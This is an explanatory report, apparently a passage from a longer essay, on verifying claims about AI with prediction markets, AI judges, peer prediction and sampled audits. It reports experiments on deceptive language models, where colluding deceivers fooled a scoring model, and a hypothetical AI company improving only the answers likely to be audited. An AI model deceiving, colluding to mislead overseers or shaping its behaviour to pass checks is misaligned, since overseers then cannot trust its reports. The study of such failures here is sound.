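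Platforms also clarify their rules while people are trading. Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications by question creators on Polymarket, most of them issued after the formal request for an answer had been made but before anyone had proposed one. It seems hard to predict which questions will need this attention. Wen and colleagues showed four AI models the rules of 1,098 Polymarket questions, half of which had led to disputes, and asked whether each had been disputed. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A sponsor with 10,000 questions therefore can't expect an AI model to find the troublesome ones by reading their wording.

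### When the jury has a stake

Token holders can also get a clear question wrong. In March 2025, Polymarket had a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal before April, and it drew about $7 million in trading. UMA's voters settled it as "yes" although no qualifying agreement existed, and Polymarket blamed a large holder of UMA tokens. A Wall Street Journal analysis found that some people voting on disputes had bets on the same markets (described in Chepkova, 2026, *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*).

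A voter who joins a dishonest majority loses nothing, because UMA counts whatever the majority chose as the correct answer. Among about 3,000 disputed Polymarket markets, Liu and colleagues found 24 in which the possible winnings from a false ruling exceeded the stake needed to control the vote. These markets had a lot of money in them, whereas winning $50 on Arizona's election rules would give nobody a reason to buy a vote.

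Liu and colleagues propose adding a trusted reviewer who can overrule a vote and confiscate the stakes of those who voted wrongly. They prove that this makes manipulation unprofitable as long as enough stake backs each market and every question has a clear right answer, which the suit question did not have. In their simulations, rewards of about $120 per dispute would get enough voters to check the evidence in 99% of the markets that the system could secure, assuming a check takes about five minutes at $12 an hour.

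For 100 disputes, that comes to at most about $12,000. But someone also has to find the first answer to all 10,000 questions. If each takes a lawyer ten minutes, this costs $500,000, as much as checking the claims without a market.

### AI judges

An AI judge would cost far less. Kota reports that a UMA bot settles questions with about 90% accuracy for roughly half a cent each, or about $50 for 10,000 questions.

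The most developed proposal comes from a16z crypto, an investor in the industry. The creator of a contract would choose a version of an AI model, the exact prompt, and the information sources the model may use, and record these choices on a blockchain before trading opens. Traders could inspect them before deciding whether to bet. At the deadline, the model's answer would determine who gets paid. Nobody could bribe the model, and it would hold no bets. a16z crypto acknowledges that someone could still plant false stories in the sources, or try to influence the model's training data years ahead. The proposal includes no accuracy figures.

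According to the essay, a judge "doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable", since traders can allow for its known mistakes. This standard is reasonable for a fair bet but bad for checking claims. If traders know that the judge will get Arizona's deadline wrong, they will price the contract at nearly a dollar, and a voter who relies on that price will miss the real deadline.

A fixed judge also makes the market pointless for facts that are already public. Any trader could run the same model with the same prompt on the first day and move the price to its verdict. The sponsor could have run the model without a market, for half a cent. AI judges make more sense for future events, where the evidence doesn't exist yet. But by the time it does, the model may be out of date, or its developer may have withdrawn it.

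Kota tested three AI judges, GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, on 1,189 Kalshi questions that had closed since May 2025. Each used the same search results to decide what had happened. The best model agreed with Kalshi's own settlement 82.4% of the time, compared with 59% for always answering "no". Combining the models' votes, weighted by confidence, raised agreement only to 83.4%. Letting them debate lowered it to about 76%, because confidently wrong models led others to change correct answers.

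These are small or old models, and the best current ones would surely do better. The tested models scored above 92% on sports and finance but below 67% on questions about companies, where many claims about AI would fall. When all three agreed with high confidence, they were right 97.9% of the time, but this covered only 47% of the questions. On the rest, they were right about 71% of the time. With the same results, an exchange with 10,000 questions could settle 4,700 automatically, with about 100 errors, and would need people for the other 5,300.

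Wen and colleagues tested models on harder cases, 259 disputed Polymarket questions. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the final ruling 89.6% of the time, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 88.0%, and a search version of GPT-4o 71.4%. A perfect score would mean matching all of UMA's decisions, including any bad ones. The models also had web access and were only told to ignore anything published after the ruling, so some may have found the answer.

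### When the judge makes the same mistake

Average accuracy can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose an AI judge with 90% accuracy rules on 10,000 chatbot answers about voting, of which 1,200 are false. It makes 1,000 mistakes, which could be mostly false answers it accepts or mostly true answers it rejects.

| | Judge errs equally often on true and false answers | Judge shares many of the chatbot's errors |
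|---|---|---|
| False answers it catches | 1,080 of 1,200 | 600 of 1,200 |
| True answers it rules false | 880 of 8,800 | 400 of 8,800 |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |

Even in the better case, 45% of the answers the judge ruled false would be true. In the worse case, it would also confirm half of the chatbot's errors. A judge that answered from memory could easily repeat the chatbots' outdated deadline for Arizona. The election lawyer who bet against that deadline would then lose her $16, and next time she would either stay away or bet on the chatbots' wrong answer.

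Combining models from different companies helps less than it would if their mistakes were unrelated. Three judges that were each right 80% of the time would then be right 90% of the time by majority vote. Kota's three models came from three companies, yet the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. Some of that correlation may have come from reading the same search results. Giving the judge the text of the current law is a better remedy, but someone has to find the right text for each question, which is much of the work that the judge was supposed to save.

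### Paying people whose answers nobody can check

Economists have designed payments for cases where the answer is unknown or too expensive to find. In peer prediction, a reviewer earns money when her answer helps predict another reviewer's answer.

Suppose two reviewers separately check the Arizona claim. Before they start, it has an 88% chance of being true, and each of them reaches the right conclusion 90% of the time. A third person, called the expert, estimates how likely the second reviewer's answer is, both before and after seeing the first reviewer's. The first reviewer then receives

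$10 × ln(probability after ÷ probability before).

| | Second reviewer says "true" | Second reviewer says "false" |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer says "true" | $0.99 | −$5.60 |
| First reviewer says "false" | −$5.60 | $10.15 |

Reviewers earn more for agreeing on "false" than on "true" because agreement on "false" is more surprising. If the first reviewer finds that the claim is false, there is a 54% chance that the second will too. She can expect to earn $2.92 by saying so and to lose $2.57 by saying "true". If she finds that it is true, she can expect to earn 26 cents by saying so and to lose $3.84 by saying "false". A reviewer who skips the check and always says "true" can expect to lose 30 cents.

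Peer prediction saves the sponsor the cost of a judge, but the sponsor still has to pay for the research. An honest reviewer earns an average of 78 cents per claim. To cover each reviewer's $50 of research, the sponsor would have to raise the $10 in the formula to about $640, and would then pay the two reviewers an average of $100 in total per claim.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) prove in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* that if the reviewers and the expert share the same beliefs about how everyone's answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to lie. No other equilibrium gives anyone a higher average reward. They also prove an approximate version of this result for participants with different beliefs, provided there are many reviewers and experts and their beliefs come from the same distribution.

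Neither result rules out collusion. Under the table above, two reviewers who agreed to say "true" every time, without looking anything up, would collect 99 cents each, more than honest reviewers earn. The theory avoids this by assuming that the expert knows how the reviewers behave, though a real expert might take a long time to notice the collusion. An expert who knew about it would predict "true" with certainty before and after seeing the first answer, and the payment would be zero.

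Shared error is harder to fix because the reviewers may be honest. If both consult the same outdated web page, they both mark a false claim as true and get paid.

### Surprisingly common answers

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, is meant to reward people who know something that most others don't. Everyone gives an answer and predicts what share of people will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Respondents also earn points for accurate predictions.

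In this invented example, a large group answers the question about Arizona's deadline.

| Answer | Share who gave it | Average predicted share | Score for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five business days | 70% | 85% | ln(0.70 ÷ 0.85) = −0.19 |
| Five calendar days | 30% | 15% | ln(0.30 ÷ 0.15) = 0.69 |

(The averages are geometric.) The correct answer wins even though most people got it wrong, because people who know the new law also know that many others haven't heard of it. People who rely on the old law don't realise there is anything to disagree about.

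Prelec's proof that honesty is an equilibrium requires many respondents who share the same prior beliefs and treat their own answer as evidence of what others will say. If hardly anyone has read the new law, the right answer is rare and people expect it to be rare, so it earns no bonus. A company could also make a false answer surprisingly common. If it controlled 30% of the accounts and they all gave that answer, the scores would look just like those in the table.

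### A test on language models

Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction on language models, using 37,079 questions from 85 subjects. The models wrote out their reasoning, typically in 300 to 1,000 words. A small model acted as the expert and estimated how much one model's text helped to predict another's. Because the answers are long, a model can score well even when it disagrees with the majority. For example, a model that wrote "the law changed this year, but most websites still give the old deadline" would help the expert predict the other models' wrong answers, and could earn a high score for it.

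In one experiment, researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, without using the correct answers. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model had only 135 million parameters.

Qiu and colleagues also compared honest and deceptive copies of the same model. Across 36 pairings of expert and participant, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of the questions, where chance would give 50%. The method tended to work better when the expert was much weaker than the models it was scoring. They suggest that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone, so a misleading text damages its predictions more. A small model asked simply to grade answers did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times its size.

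The results were much weaker for finding mistakes than for finding lies. The correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct was highest, at 0.19, with a 500-million-parameter expert and fell to −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Asking the larger model to grade the answers directly gave a correlation of 0.24. Correlations with a yes/no outcome tend to be low, so the researchers also compared average scores with average accuracy by subject.

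| Subject | Correlation between average score and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

The method worked best in subjects where a reader can follow the reasoning. In general knowledge, higher scores went with lower accuracy, although that result may rest on few data points. This suggests the method would work poorly for checking election deadlines, which nobody can work out by reasoning.

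Collusion also mattered in practice. When one of four models was deceptive, it scored lower than the honest ones. With two or three deceivers, a 7-billion-parameter expert scored the deceivers higher. A much weaker expert still scored the honest models higher with two deceivers, but its results were mixed with three. The experiments used models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, which are far behind current ones. Better models might share fewer mistakes, but they might also be better at colluding.

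### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen apply a similar idea to a market. In their self-resolving market, traders report probabilities one after another, and the market has a fixed chance of ending after each report. Hossain and colleagues explain that earlier traders are paid according to how well they predicted the last report, which is used in place of the outcome. The last trader has seen everyone else's reports, so hers should be the best informed. Honest reporting is an equilibrium if traders share the same prior beliefs and expect the others to be honest.

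With Hanson's market maker, an expert can lose money by correcting a false claim. Suppose b is $13.60 and the lawyer moves the price of the false Arizona claim from 88% to 2%. If the last trader also reports 2%, she earns about $27. If the last trader has never read the law and puts the price back to 88%, she loses about $42. In a thin market, a chatbot company that makes most of the reports will probably make the last one too. The random ending prevents the company from knowing which report will count, but it can keep making the same report.

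The evidence markets of Hossain and colleagues settle on evidence that outsiders can inspect. In a market on which of two AI models is better at reviewing contracts, traders can bet on either model, and anyone can submit test cases. In Gensyn's example, a litigator who has never placed a bet submits a clause that one model misreads and the other gets right, and the market pays her for it.

The payment comes from changing b. The sponsor starts with a high b, and each useful piece of evidence lowers it. If the litigator's clause lowers b by $20 and she leaves the odds unchanged, she can expect to earn

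$20 × [−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)],

where p is the current price. That is $13.86 when the price is 50% and $2.69 when it is 97%, so evidence earns the most when traders are least certain.

Once the market has enough test cases, a lottery picks between the models, and the model with more correct answers has better odds. The designer sets a "temperature", which controls how closely the odds follow the results. Hossain and colleagues prove a limit on how much a trader can change the odds by hiding evidence. The next table applies their formulas to an example in which model A passes 70 of 100 test cases and model B passes 50.

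| Temperature | A's chance of winning | Limit on the change from hiding 10 test cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88% | 50 percentage points |
| 1 | 55% | 5 percentage points |

A high temperature protects the market from people who hide evidence, but it makes the price nearly useless. At a temperature of 1, a contract on model A should trade at about 55 cents even after everyone has seen A pass 20 more cases than B. Gensyn, the company behind the proposal, accepts this and says people should read the answer from the test cases instead, which makes an evidence market mainly a way to pay for a good test.

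The proofs assume that traders already have their evidence, so they leave out what it takes to find it. A group that pooled its test cases could also have more influence than the designer had allowed for. The proofs also assume that traders may hide evidence but can't fake it, so somebody has to reject the fakes. Hossain and colleagues rule out peer prediction for that job because the reviewers might have bets on the result. They use an AI judge instead, and anyone who stakes money and submits a written argument can appeal. In Kota's debates, confident but mistaken arguments changed right answers into wrong ones, which is a reason to worry about such appeals.

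The judge could also make the same errors as the models it is testing. If it misreads the litigator's clause the same way as the model whose error she found, it will reject her test case as wrong, and she will have to risk her own money to have it reinstated.

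## Can every claim be priced if only a few are checked?

A sponsor can avoid most of the cost of settlement by checking only a random sample of claims. Forecasters price every claim without knowing which ones the sponsor will check. After trading closes, the sponsor draws a few at random, pays for a proper check of each, and settles those contracts. Everyone who traded on the other claims gets a refund. The audit rate is the share of claims that the sponsor checks.

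### Fewer checks need bigger payouts

Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a chatbot's answer is false costs 12 cents, which implies a 12% chance that the answer is false. A trader researches the question and estimates the chance at 20%. If the sponsor checks every claim, the trader expects to make 8 cents per contract. If the sponsor checks only 2% of claims and refunds trades on the rest, the trader expects to make 0.16 cents. She still does best by pricing the contract at her true estimate, but she has almost no reason to do the research.

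To restore the incentive, the sponsor has to divide gains and losses on the checked claims by the audit rate. At a 2% audit rate, this multiplies them by 50. If q is the audit rate, r is the trader's probability and p is the price, her expected profit is q × (r − p)/q, or r − p, the same as when the sponsor checks everything.

A market doesn't have to refund trades on claims that go unchecked. Liu, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Markets*, describe a version in which contracts on unchecked claims pay nothing and winning contracts on checked claims pay 1 divided by the audit rate. The table shows how the trader fares under each arrangement.

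| | Sponsor checks every claim | Sponsor checks 2%, with refunds | Sponsor checks 2%, no refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she puts up | $0.12 | $6.00 | $0.12 |
| Result if there is no check | n/a | $0 | −$0.12 |
| Result if a check finds the answer false | +$0.88 | +$44.00 | +$49.88 |
| Result if a check finds the answer true | −$0.12 | −$6.00 | −$0.12 |
| Average profit | $0.08 | $0.08 | $0.08 |
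| Standard deviation | $0.40 | $2.88 | $3.16 |

Her average profit is the same in every column, but her risk is seven or eight times higher when the sponsor checks only 2%. Risk grows roughly with the square root of the multiplier. To restore her original balance of risk and reward, she would have to spread her money over 50 to 60 times as many unrelated claims.

Refunds mean she needs 50 times as much money to trade, but without them she loses her stake 98% of the time, even when she is right. Dropping refunds also makes a leaked audit list very valuable. Someone who learned that the answer was on the list could pay 12 cents for a contract worth $6 on average, without knowing anything about Arizona's election law. With refunds, that person would gain nothing from the list alone, because 12 cents is already a fair price for a claim the sponsor is certain to check.

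Leaving the payouts unscaled would also make manipulation cheaper. In the earlier example, a chatbot company lost $11 on average by pushing the price of its answer from 88 to 97 cents. With a 98% chance of a refund, its average loss would be only 22 cents.

### Ten thousand claims, 200 checks

Suppose the sponsor has 10,000 chatbot answers and checks 200. Traders still need about $50 per claim to cover their research, or $500,000 in total. Since only checked claims pay out, the sponsor has to pay an average of $2,500 on each of them. It would pay traders the same total if it checked all 10,000, so sampling saves money only on the official checks.

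| Cost of one official check | Check all 10,000 claims, no market | Price all 10,000, check 200 |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $500,000 | $510,000 |
| $10,000 | $100 million | $2.5 million |

The market is a waste of money for election deadlines, because a lawyer can look them up as cheaply as a trader can. Sampling is attractive when an official check costs far more than an informed opinion, as it would for a claim about a model's safety that takes a laboratory weeks to test. The sponsor then gets official answers on 200 claims and only opinions on the other 9,800, so the saving is worthwhile only if the opinions are good.

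Traders bear a lot of risk in this example. Suppose one spends $5,000 researching 100 answers and finds that 12 are false. With Hanson's market maker and payouts multiplied by 50, she earns about $870 for each true answer that the sponsor checks and about $14,400 for each false one. She breaks even on average, but there is a 13% chance that the sponsor checks none of her 100 answers and a 78% chance that it checks none of the 12 false ones, so she would lose money nearly four times out of five. A large trading firm could absorb that risk, but a part-time expert probably couldn't.

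The sponsor could also use the 200 checks to estimate the chatbot's overall reliability to within about 4.5 percentage points. The checks would be less useful for measuring how well the prices pick out errors, because only about 24 of the 200 answers would be false.

### SCORE

The largest test of this design had 3,000 claims from published social science. It was part of SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), which DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched in 2019. The claims came from papers published in 60 journals between 2009 and 2018 (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2020, *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?*). A claim counted as replicated if a repeat of the study with new data found a statistically significant effect in the same direction. Dreber (2019) told prospective forecasters in *You are invited to join Replication Markets*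 that an independent team would choose about 200 of the claims at random for testing.

Two teams rated the claims separately. Replication Markets ran surveys and prediction markets, while repliCATS used structured discussion in small groups. Each group member read the paper and privately gave a lowest, highest and best estimate of the chance that the claim would replicate, with reasons. Members then saw each other's estimates and reasons under pseudonyms, discussed them, and privately revised their own. The team combined the revised estimates with a formula. *repliCATS-SCORE* describes 38 such formulas, along with data on 4,000 claims, because the project continued beyond the original 3,000.

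Replication Markets ran monthly rounds of about 300 claims. Each round had a week of surveys followed by two weeks of trading. Under the rules described in *Estimating credibility of science claims* (Gordon 2021), each trader got 300 points per round, with a bonus of up to 30% for regular participation, and lost any unspent points. An automated market maker used Hanson's logarithmic rule. Opening prices depended on the p-value in the original paper. Claims with the lowest p-values, and so the strongest evidence, opened at 80%, and the others at 40% or 30%.

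Contracts on claims that nobody replicated paid zero, but traders had bought them with free points and so lost no money of their own. Each round had a prize pool of about $9,000, or $30 per claim. The team expected only ten replications per round, so it budgeted $900 for each claim that settled. Traders shared the pool in proportion to the points they won.

Under these rules, moving one claim from 40% to 70% took 100 points, a third of a trader's monthly allowance, so a trader could make only three corrections of that size among 300 claims. More than 1,500 people had signed up, but about 150 were active in early 2020, according to Liu, Gordon and colleagues. Together, those 150 had enough points for one or two such corrections per claim. A later round on 100 COVID-19 claims averaged 16 traders per claim.

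Replication results would take at least a year, so the team also paid monthly prizes for survey forecasts. The top four forecasters on each batch of ten claims won $80, $40, $20 and $20. The team ranked people before the outcomes were known by using a surrogate scoring rule, a method that estimates each outcome from other people's forecasts and corrects for the estimated error rate.

Suppose the guesses are wrong 20% of the time, and a forecaster gives a claim a 90% chance of replicating. Her Brier score is 0.01 if it replicates and 0.81 if it doesn't. The rule gives her (0.8 × 0.01 − 0.2 × 0.81) ÷ 0.6, or −0.26, when the guess is "replicates", and (0.8 × 0.81 − 0.2 × 0.01) ÷ 0.6, or 1.08, when it is "fails". If the claim does replicate, she gets the first score 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time, which averages to her true Brier score of 0.01. Like peer prediction, the correction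 fails if the forecasters share a mistake that the estimated error rate doesn't capture.

One of the most successful participants was a blogger with the pen name Alvaro de Menard. *What's Wrong with Social Science and How to Fix It* (2020) describes skimming 2,578 papers in a year at about two and a half minutes each, around 107 hours in total, and finishing first in six of the ten market rounds. But the replications weren't finished then, so the rankings presumably reflected prices or other people's forecasts rather than whether the papers' findings replicated.

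The planned prizes come to about $138,000 for ten rounds, or $46 per claim, although de Menard put the total at about $200,000. The replications cost far more. HigherGov, a database of US government awards, lists an award of $6.76 million to the Center for Open Science, the nonprofit that coordinated them, up from an initial $3.2 million. That money also paid for selecting claims and building the infrastructure. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that the programme successfully replicated 151 of the 274 claims it tested. If half the award went on these attempts, each cost about $12,000, and replicating all 3,000 claims would have cost $37 million.

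Forecasting was also much faster than checking. Forecasters had rated the 3,000 claims by mid-2020, but the pandemic delayed the replications, and the main results appeared only in 2026. Traders betting their own money would have had it tied up for years. A delay that long would make most answers about AI models useless.

### What 37 replications can show

*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares forecasts from two teams, Replication Markets and repliCATS, with the results of 37 high-powered replications. Both teams had a median AUC of 0.76, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.82 for Replication Markets and from 0.68 to 0.81 for repliCATS. These ranges presumably come from different ways of combining the forecasts, so they don't include the uncertainty from having only 37 outcomes.

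That uncertainty is large. For an AUC of A, measured on m claims that replicated and n that failed, a standard approximation is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] ÷ (m × n),

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). If 19 of the 37 claims replicated and 18 failed, the standard error is about 0.08, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.60 to 0.92. Both methods are very probably better than guessing. They could be anywhere from barely useful to excellent.

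The tie between them therefore means little. Both teams rated the same claims, so some of the luck cancels out. But even if their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the 95% margin on the difference in AUC would be about 0.16 either way. Markets could be clearly better or clearly worse than discussion and still produce this result. Replication Markets was on the right side of 50% for 73% of the claims and repliCATS for 68%, a difference of two claims out of 37. Detecting a true gap of 0.05 in AUC with reasonable confidence would take around 700 replications.

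Earlier markets in which every claim was due for a check are a more useful comparison. Gordon pooled four such projects and found that prices were on the right side of 50% for 75 of 103 claims, also 73%. This is the best evidence that random audits can work, since traders did about as well when they knew that most of their bets would never settle. The evidence is still weak, because the SCORE figure has a margin of error of about 14 points and the two groups of markets covered different claims.

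Discussion had looked much better in earlier work. *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation with the repliCATS* reports an AUC of 0.94 and 84% accuracy in a validation study. The later drop could be due to luck, harder claims, or less careful work when people had thousands of papers to get through. The Center for Open Science reports a modest relationship between expert predictions and the programme's measures of repeatability.

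An AUC of 0.76 would still be useful for chatbot answers. Suppose 1,200 of 10,000 answers are false, and ratings of the true and false answers follow two bell curves of equal width. The 1,000 answers rated most doubtful would include about 380 false ones, compared with 120 in a random 1,000. A company could fix many errors by checking only those 1,000, but it would miss more than two-thirds of the false answers.

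### Trading against talking

A smaller study, *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025), compared the two methods on 100 claims from newer papers that had not been peer reviewed. Replicators tested 35 of the claims, and 29 of the tests had enough statistical power to use. Two groups of experienced researchers and two of undergraduates, each with four to six members, discussed and rated each claim. Separately, Replication Markets ran a survey with an average of 37 people per claim and a market with 16.

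| Method | On the right side of 50% | Correlation with outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicting success | 66% | n/a |
| Opening price, based only on the p-value | 76% | 0.47 |
| Final market price | 69% | 0.41 |
| Survey average | 72% | 0.49 |
| Experienced discussion groups | 64% | 0.25 |
| Undergraduate discussion groups | 66% | 0.18 |

(The correlations for the discussion groups use a slightly different formula from the others.)

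Nineteen of the 29 claims replicated, so someone who predicted success every time would have matched the discussion groups, which predicted 19 outcomes correctly. The final market price predicted 20 correctly and the opening price 22. Two weeks of trading therefore seem to have added no accuracy to the opening price, which a computer could set almost instantly by rule. With so few claims, though, a difference of one or two could easily be due to chance.

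Discussion cost more than the survey. The 98 experienced participants each received $200 for rating ten claims, which comes to almost $200 per claim, while the survey prizes came to $16 per claim. But discussion also produced written reasons, which could help someone fix an error as well as detect it.

Having more traders didn't obviously help. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026), researchers attempted to replicate all 28 claims. An average of between 40 and 48 people traded on each claim. Each trader had a stake of $50, which came to about $200 in stakes per claim. The market and a survey of the same people were both on the right side of 50% for 18 claims, or 64%. Market prices had a correlation of 0.43 with the outcomes, compared with 0.26 for the survey, and a Brier score of 0.22, compared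 with 0.24.

Someone who gave every claim in that study a 57% chance, the actual success rate, would have scored about 0.245. The market did only slightly better, partly because its prices were too high, averaging 70%. The correlation was 0.08 in the first batch of markets and 0.56 in the second, which shows how much results can vary with only a dozen or so claims per batch. Chandrashekar and colleagues conclude that forecasts can complement replications but can't replace them.

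These results don't give a sponsor a strong reason to prefer a market to a survey, which is simpler and was nearly as accurate on these questions. Participants usually took the survey before trading, so the market also benefited from traders having already thought about each claim. A market has a clearer advantage when a few people hold decisive information and can bet heavily on it, as the election lawyer could. In these studies, though, nobody could look up whether a claim would replicate.

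### Predicting one researcher's verdicts

A check can be one person's judgement instead of a replication. A small experiment on the forecasting platform Foretold used the judgement of Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for spot-checking books. She picked ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in western Europe, and spent three minutes on each to make a first estimate of its accuracy. Forecasters then predicted what she would conclude about each claim after about 45 minutes of research, without knowing which claims she would study. She drew eight at random and spent six hours on them in total.

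The average forecast of nineteen people from circles with an interest in forecasting scored about −0.5 on a logarithmic scale where zero is perfect. That is roughly equivalent to giving a 70% chance to something that then happens. Van Nostrand's own three-minute estimates scored about −4, equivalent to giving such an event a chance of about 5%. A group of online crowdworkers, paid about $15 an hour, also scored about −4, but they had less time and didn't know whose verdicts they were predicting.

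The 19 forecasters' time cost about 20% more per question than Van Nostrand's, so the sponsor would have saved money by asking her about every question. But most of the improvement came from the first two forecasts on each question. If every forecaster cost the same, two would have cost about 13% as much as she did. The organisers warned that the first forecaster on most questions was also one of the best, so two typical forecasters might do worse.

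The experiment shows that outsiders can sometimes predict a careful researcher's verdicts, but it hardly tests random audits, because Van Nostrand studied 80% of the claims, which would require a multiplier of only 1.25. Before reaching her verdicts, she also read the forecasters' notes, with their probabilities and opinions removed. Reading them may have saved her time, but it could have drawn her towards the forecasters' conclusions.

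Forecasters in such a scheme earn money for predicting the verdict, even when it is wrong, just as they would with an AI judge. Van Nostrand reached consistent conclusions when she returned to the claims later, which is reassuring, but she could have made the same mistake each time.

### From published studies to chatbot answers

The AI claims most like SCORE's are those in AI research papers. Liu, Gordon and colleagues suggest asking forecasters whether a result would hold up if someone reran the original code, tried the method on new data, or rebuilt it from scratch. Rerunning code takes little time or money, so forecasts add little there. Rebuilding a method is slow and expensive, so a conference with thousands of submissions could use forecasts to decide which papers to test.

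Chatbot claims differ because many of them repeat the same error, as with the Arizona deadline. Random checks reliably find such an error only if it affects many answers. If an outdated rule makes 20 of the 10,000 answers wrong, 200 random checks have a 67% chance of missing all of them. If it makes 200 answers wrong, that chance falls to 2%.

Because of the repetition, a sponsor can first group the answers that rest on the same fact. If the 10,000 answers rest on 1,000 distinct facts, 200 checks cover 20% of the facts, and each check settles every answer that depends on that fact. The multiplier drops from 50 to 5, which makes trading much less risky. Grouping takes work, though, and still misses errors of omission.

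Repeated errors also make a forecaster's record harder to interpret. A forecaster who spots one change in the law can be right about dozens of answers, and may look like an expert on elections in general. For the same reason, an audit of this month's answers may be little help in judging a new model trained on different data. SCORE's claims came from many separate research teams, so shared errors were probably less of a problem.

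The sponsor could also check doubtful answers more often. For example, it could check 10% of the 1,000 answers with the lowest prices and about 1.1% of the other 9,000, which again makes 200 checks. Payouts would then need a multiplier of 10 for the doubtful answers and 90 for the rest. Without different multipliers, traders could profit by pushing a price down just to make a check more likely. Even with them, a cautious trader might push a price down to move an answer into the doubtful group, where payouts are less risky. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues tried a related approach with 162 social scientists, using market prices to choose which of 41 studies to replicate.

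Traders and AI companies may also learn which kinds of claim the sponsor tends to check. In SCORE, researchers volunteered for COVID-19 replications that suited their skills and schedules, so a trader could have guessed that a simple online survey was more likely to be checked than a study of hospital records. Replication Markets asked forecasters to guess which claims would be checked, and planned to test whether they guessed correctly and whether they bet more on those claims.

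An AI company has more to gain than a trader does from such a pattern, because it can change its model. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 answers are easy to check and 2,000 are not, and the sponsor draws all 200 checks from the easy ones. The company cuts its error rate on the easy questions from 12% to 2% and leaves the rest at 12%. The audit would show an error rate of about 2%, but the true rate would be 4%, with most of the remaining errors in answers nobody checks. Traders would have no reason to price those 2,000 answers carefully, since the contracts on them would never settle.

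The sponsor can prevent this by giving every answer some chance of being checked and drawing the sample only after the company has published its answers and trading has closed. For instance, it could check 0.5% of the hard questions, with a multiplier of 200. That would mean about ten difficult checks, each of which might cost thousands of dollars, and traders would be even less likely to be paid for their work.

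## How well have markets and forecasters predicted AI developments?

The most heavily traded AI markets are bets on leaderboard rankings. Every month Polymarket lists a market on which company will have the best AI model at the end of the month, defined as the model ranked first on the text leaderboard of Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. People traded about $202 million on these markets between August 2025 and October 2026, going by the monthly figures in DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026). Kalshi's version, in which each contract names a model instead of a company, drew about $12 million. DeFi Rate publishes promotional codes for betting sites, but it takes its trading volumes from the platforms' own data.

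On Polymarket, trading fell from $36.3 million for December 2025 to $4.2 million for October 2026. Some of this trading carried little information. Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January* shows $29.0 million of trading for January 2026, including $7.5 million on whether Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, would come first. It didn't, and traders were probably buying "no" at close to a dollar for a small but nearly certain return.

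Questions closely related to the main one attract much less money. Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January (style control on)* covers the same leaderboard with scores adjusted for answer style, and that market drew $1.1 million. The market in Accrue's *Which company has the #3 AI model end of January* drew $144,000, about a two-hundredth of the main market's total.

Other real-money AI questions are hard to count. Polymarket listed 581 technology markets in August 2026, but that category also includes science and large technology companies. The crypto wallet Solflare showed eight of Kalshi's AI markets in January 2026. Six were about who would top a ranking, and they accounted for 87% of the money. The other two were about when OpenAI would achieve artificial general intelligence, or AGI ($507,000), and whether the New York Times would win its lawsuit against OpenAI ($40,000).

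Manifold and Metaculus have a wider range of questions and far fewer people on each. Their questions about AI and famous mathematical problems, which became important in 2026, had between 16 and 178 participants.

Schwarz, writing in Asterisk, counted "some dozens" of AI markets on Polymarket and Kalshi, with $25 million traded. He must have used a narrower set or a different measure of volume, because the monthly Polymarket markets alone had passed that total by then. He judged the markets too poor to help anyone choose an AI supplier or write a regulation. Kalshi's "Best AIs this week?" markets cover only the next few days, and he says experts don't consider Arena a credible measure because it relies on votes instead of scores on tasks. Schwarz's company sells AI forecasts, so he has an interest in that verdict, and he argues in the same article that people will end up asking chatbots for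 predictions. His objection to the weekly markets is still sound, because a company signing a one-year contract has no use for a forecast of next week's ranking.

The monthly markets are also a weak test of forecasting skill. Google finished first on Polymarket in every month from August 2025 to January 2026, Anthropic from February to September, and Google again in October. Anyone who always picked the previous month's winner would have been right 12 times out of 14. A price of 97 cents for Google on November 24, six days before the month ended, therefore shows little forecasting skill.

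Longer-term prices were less reliable. In January 2026, Kalshi's market on the best AI at the end of the year gave Google's Gemini a 51% chance and xAI's Grok 24%. That left about 25% for everyone else, including Anthropic, which then led Polymarket's monthly markets for eight months. Traders may still be right about Google in December.

### Mostly too slow

The clearest evidence that forecasters have underestimated AI comes from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, some of them experts in the subjects and others "superforecasters" with excellent records in earlier contests. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, shows the probability each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

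| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
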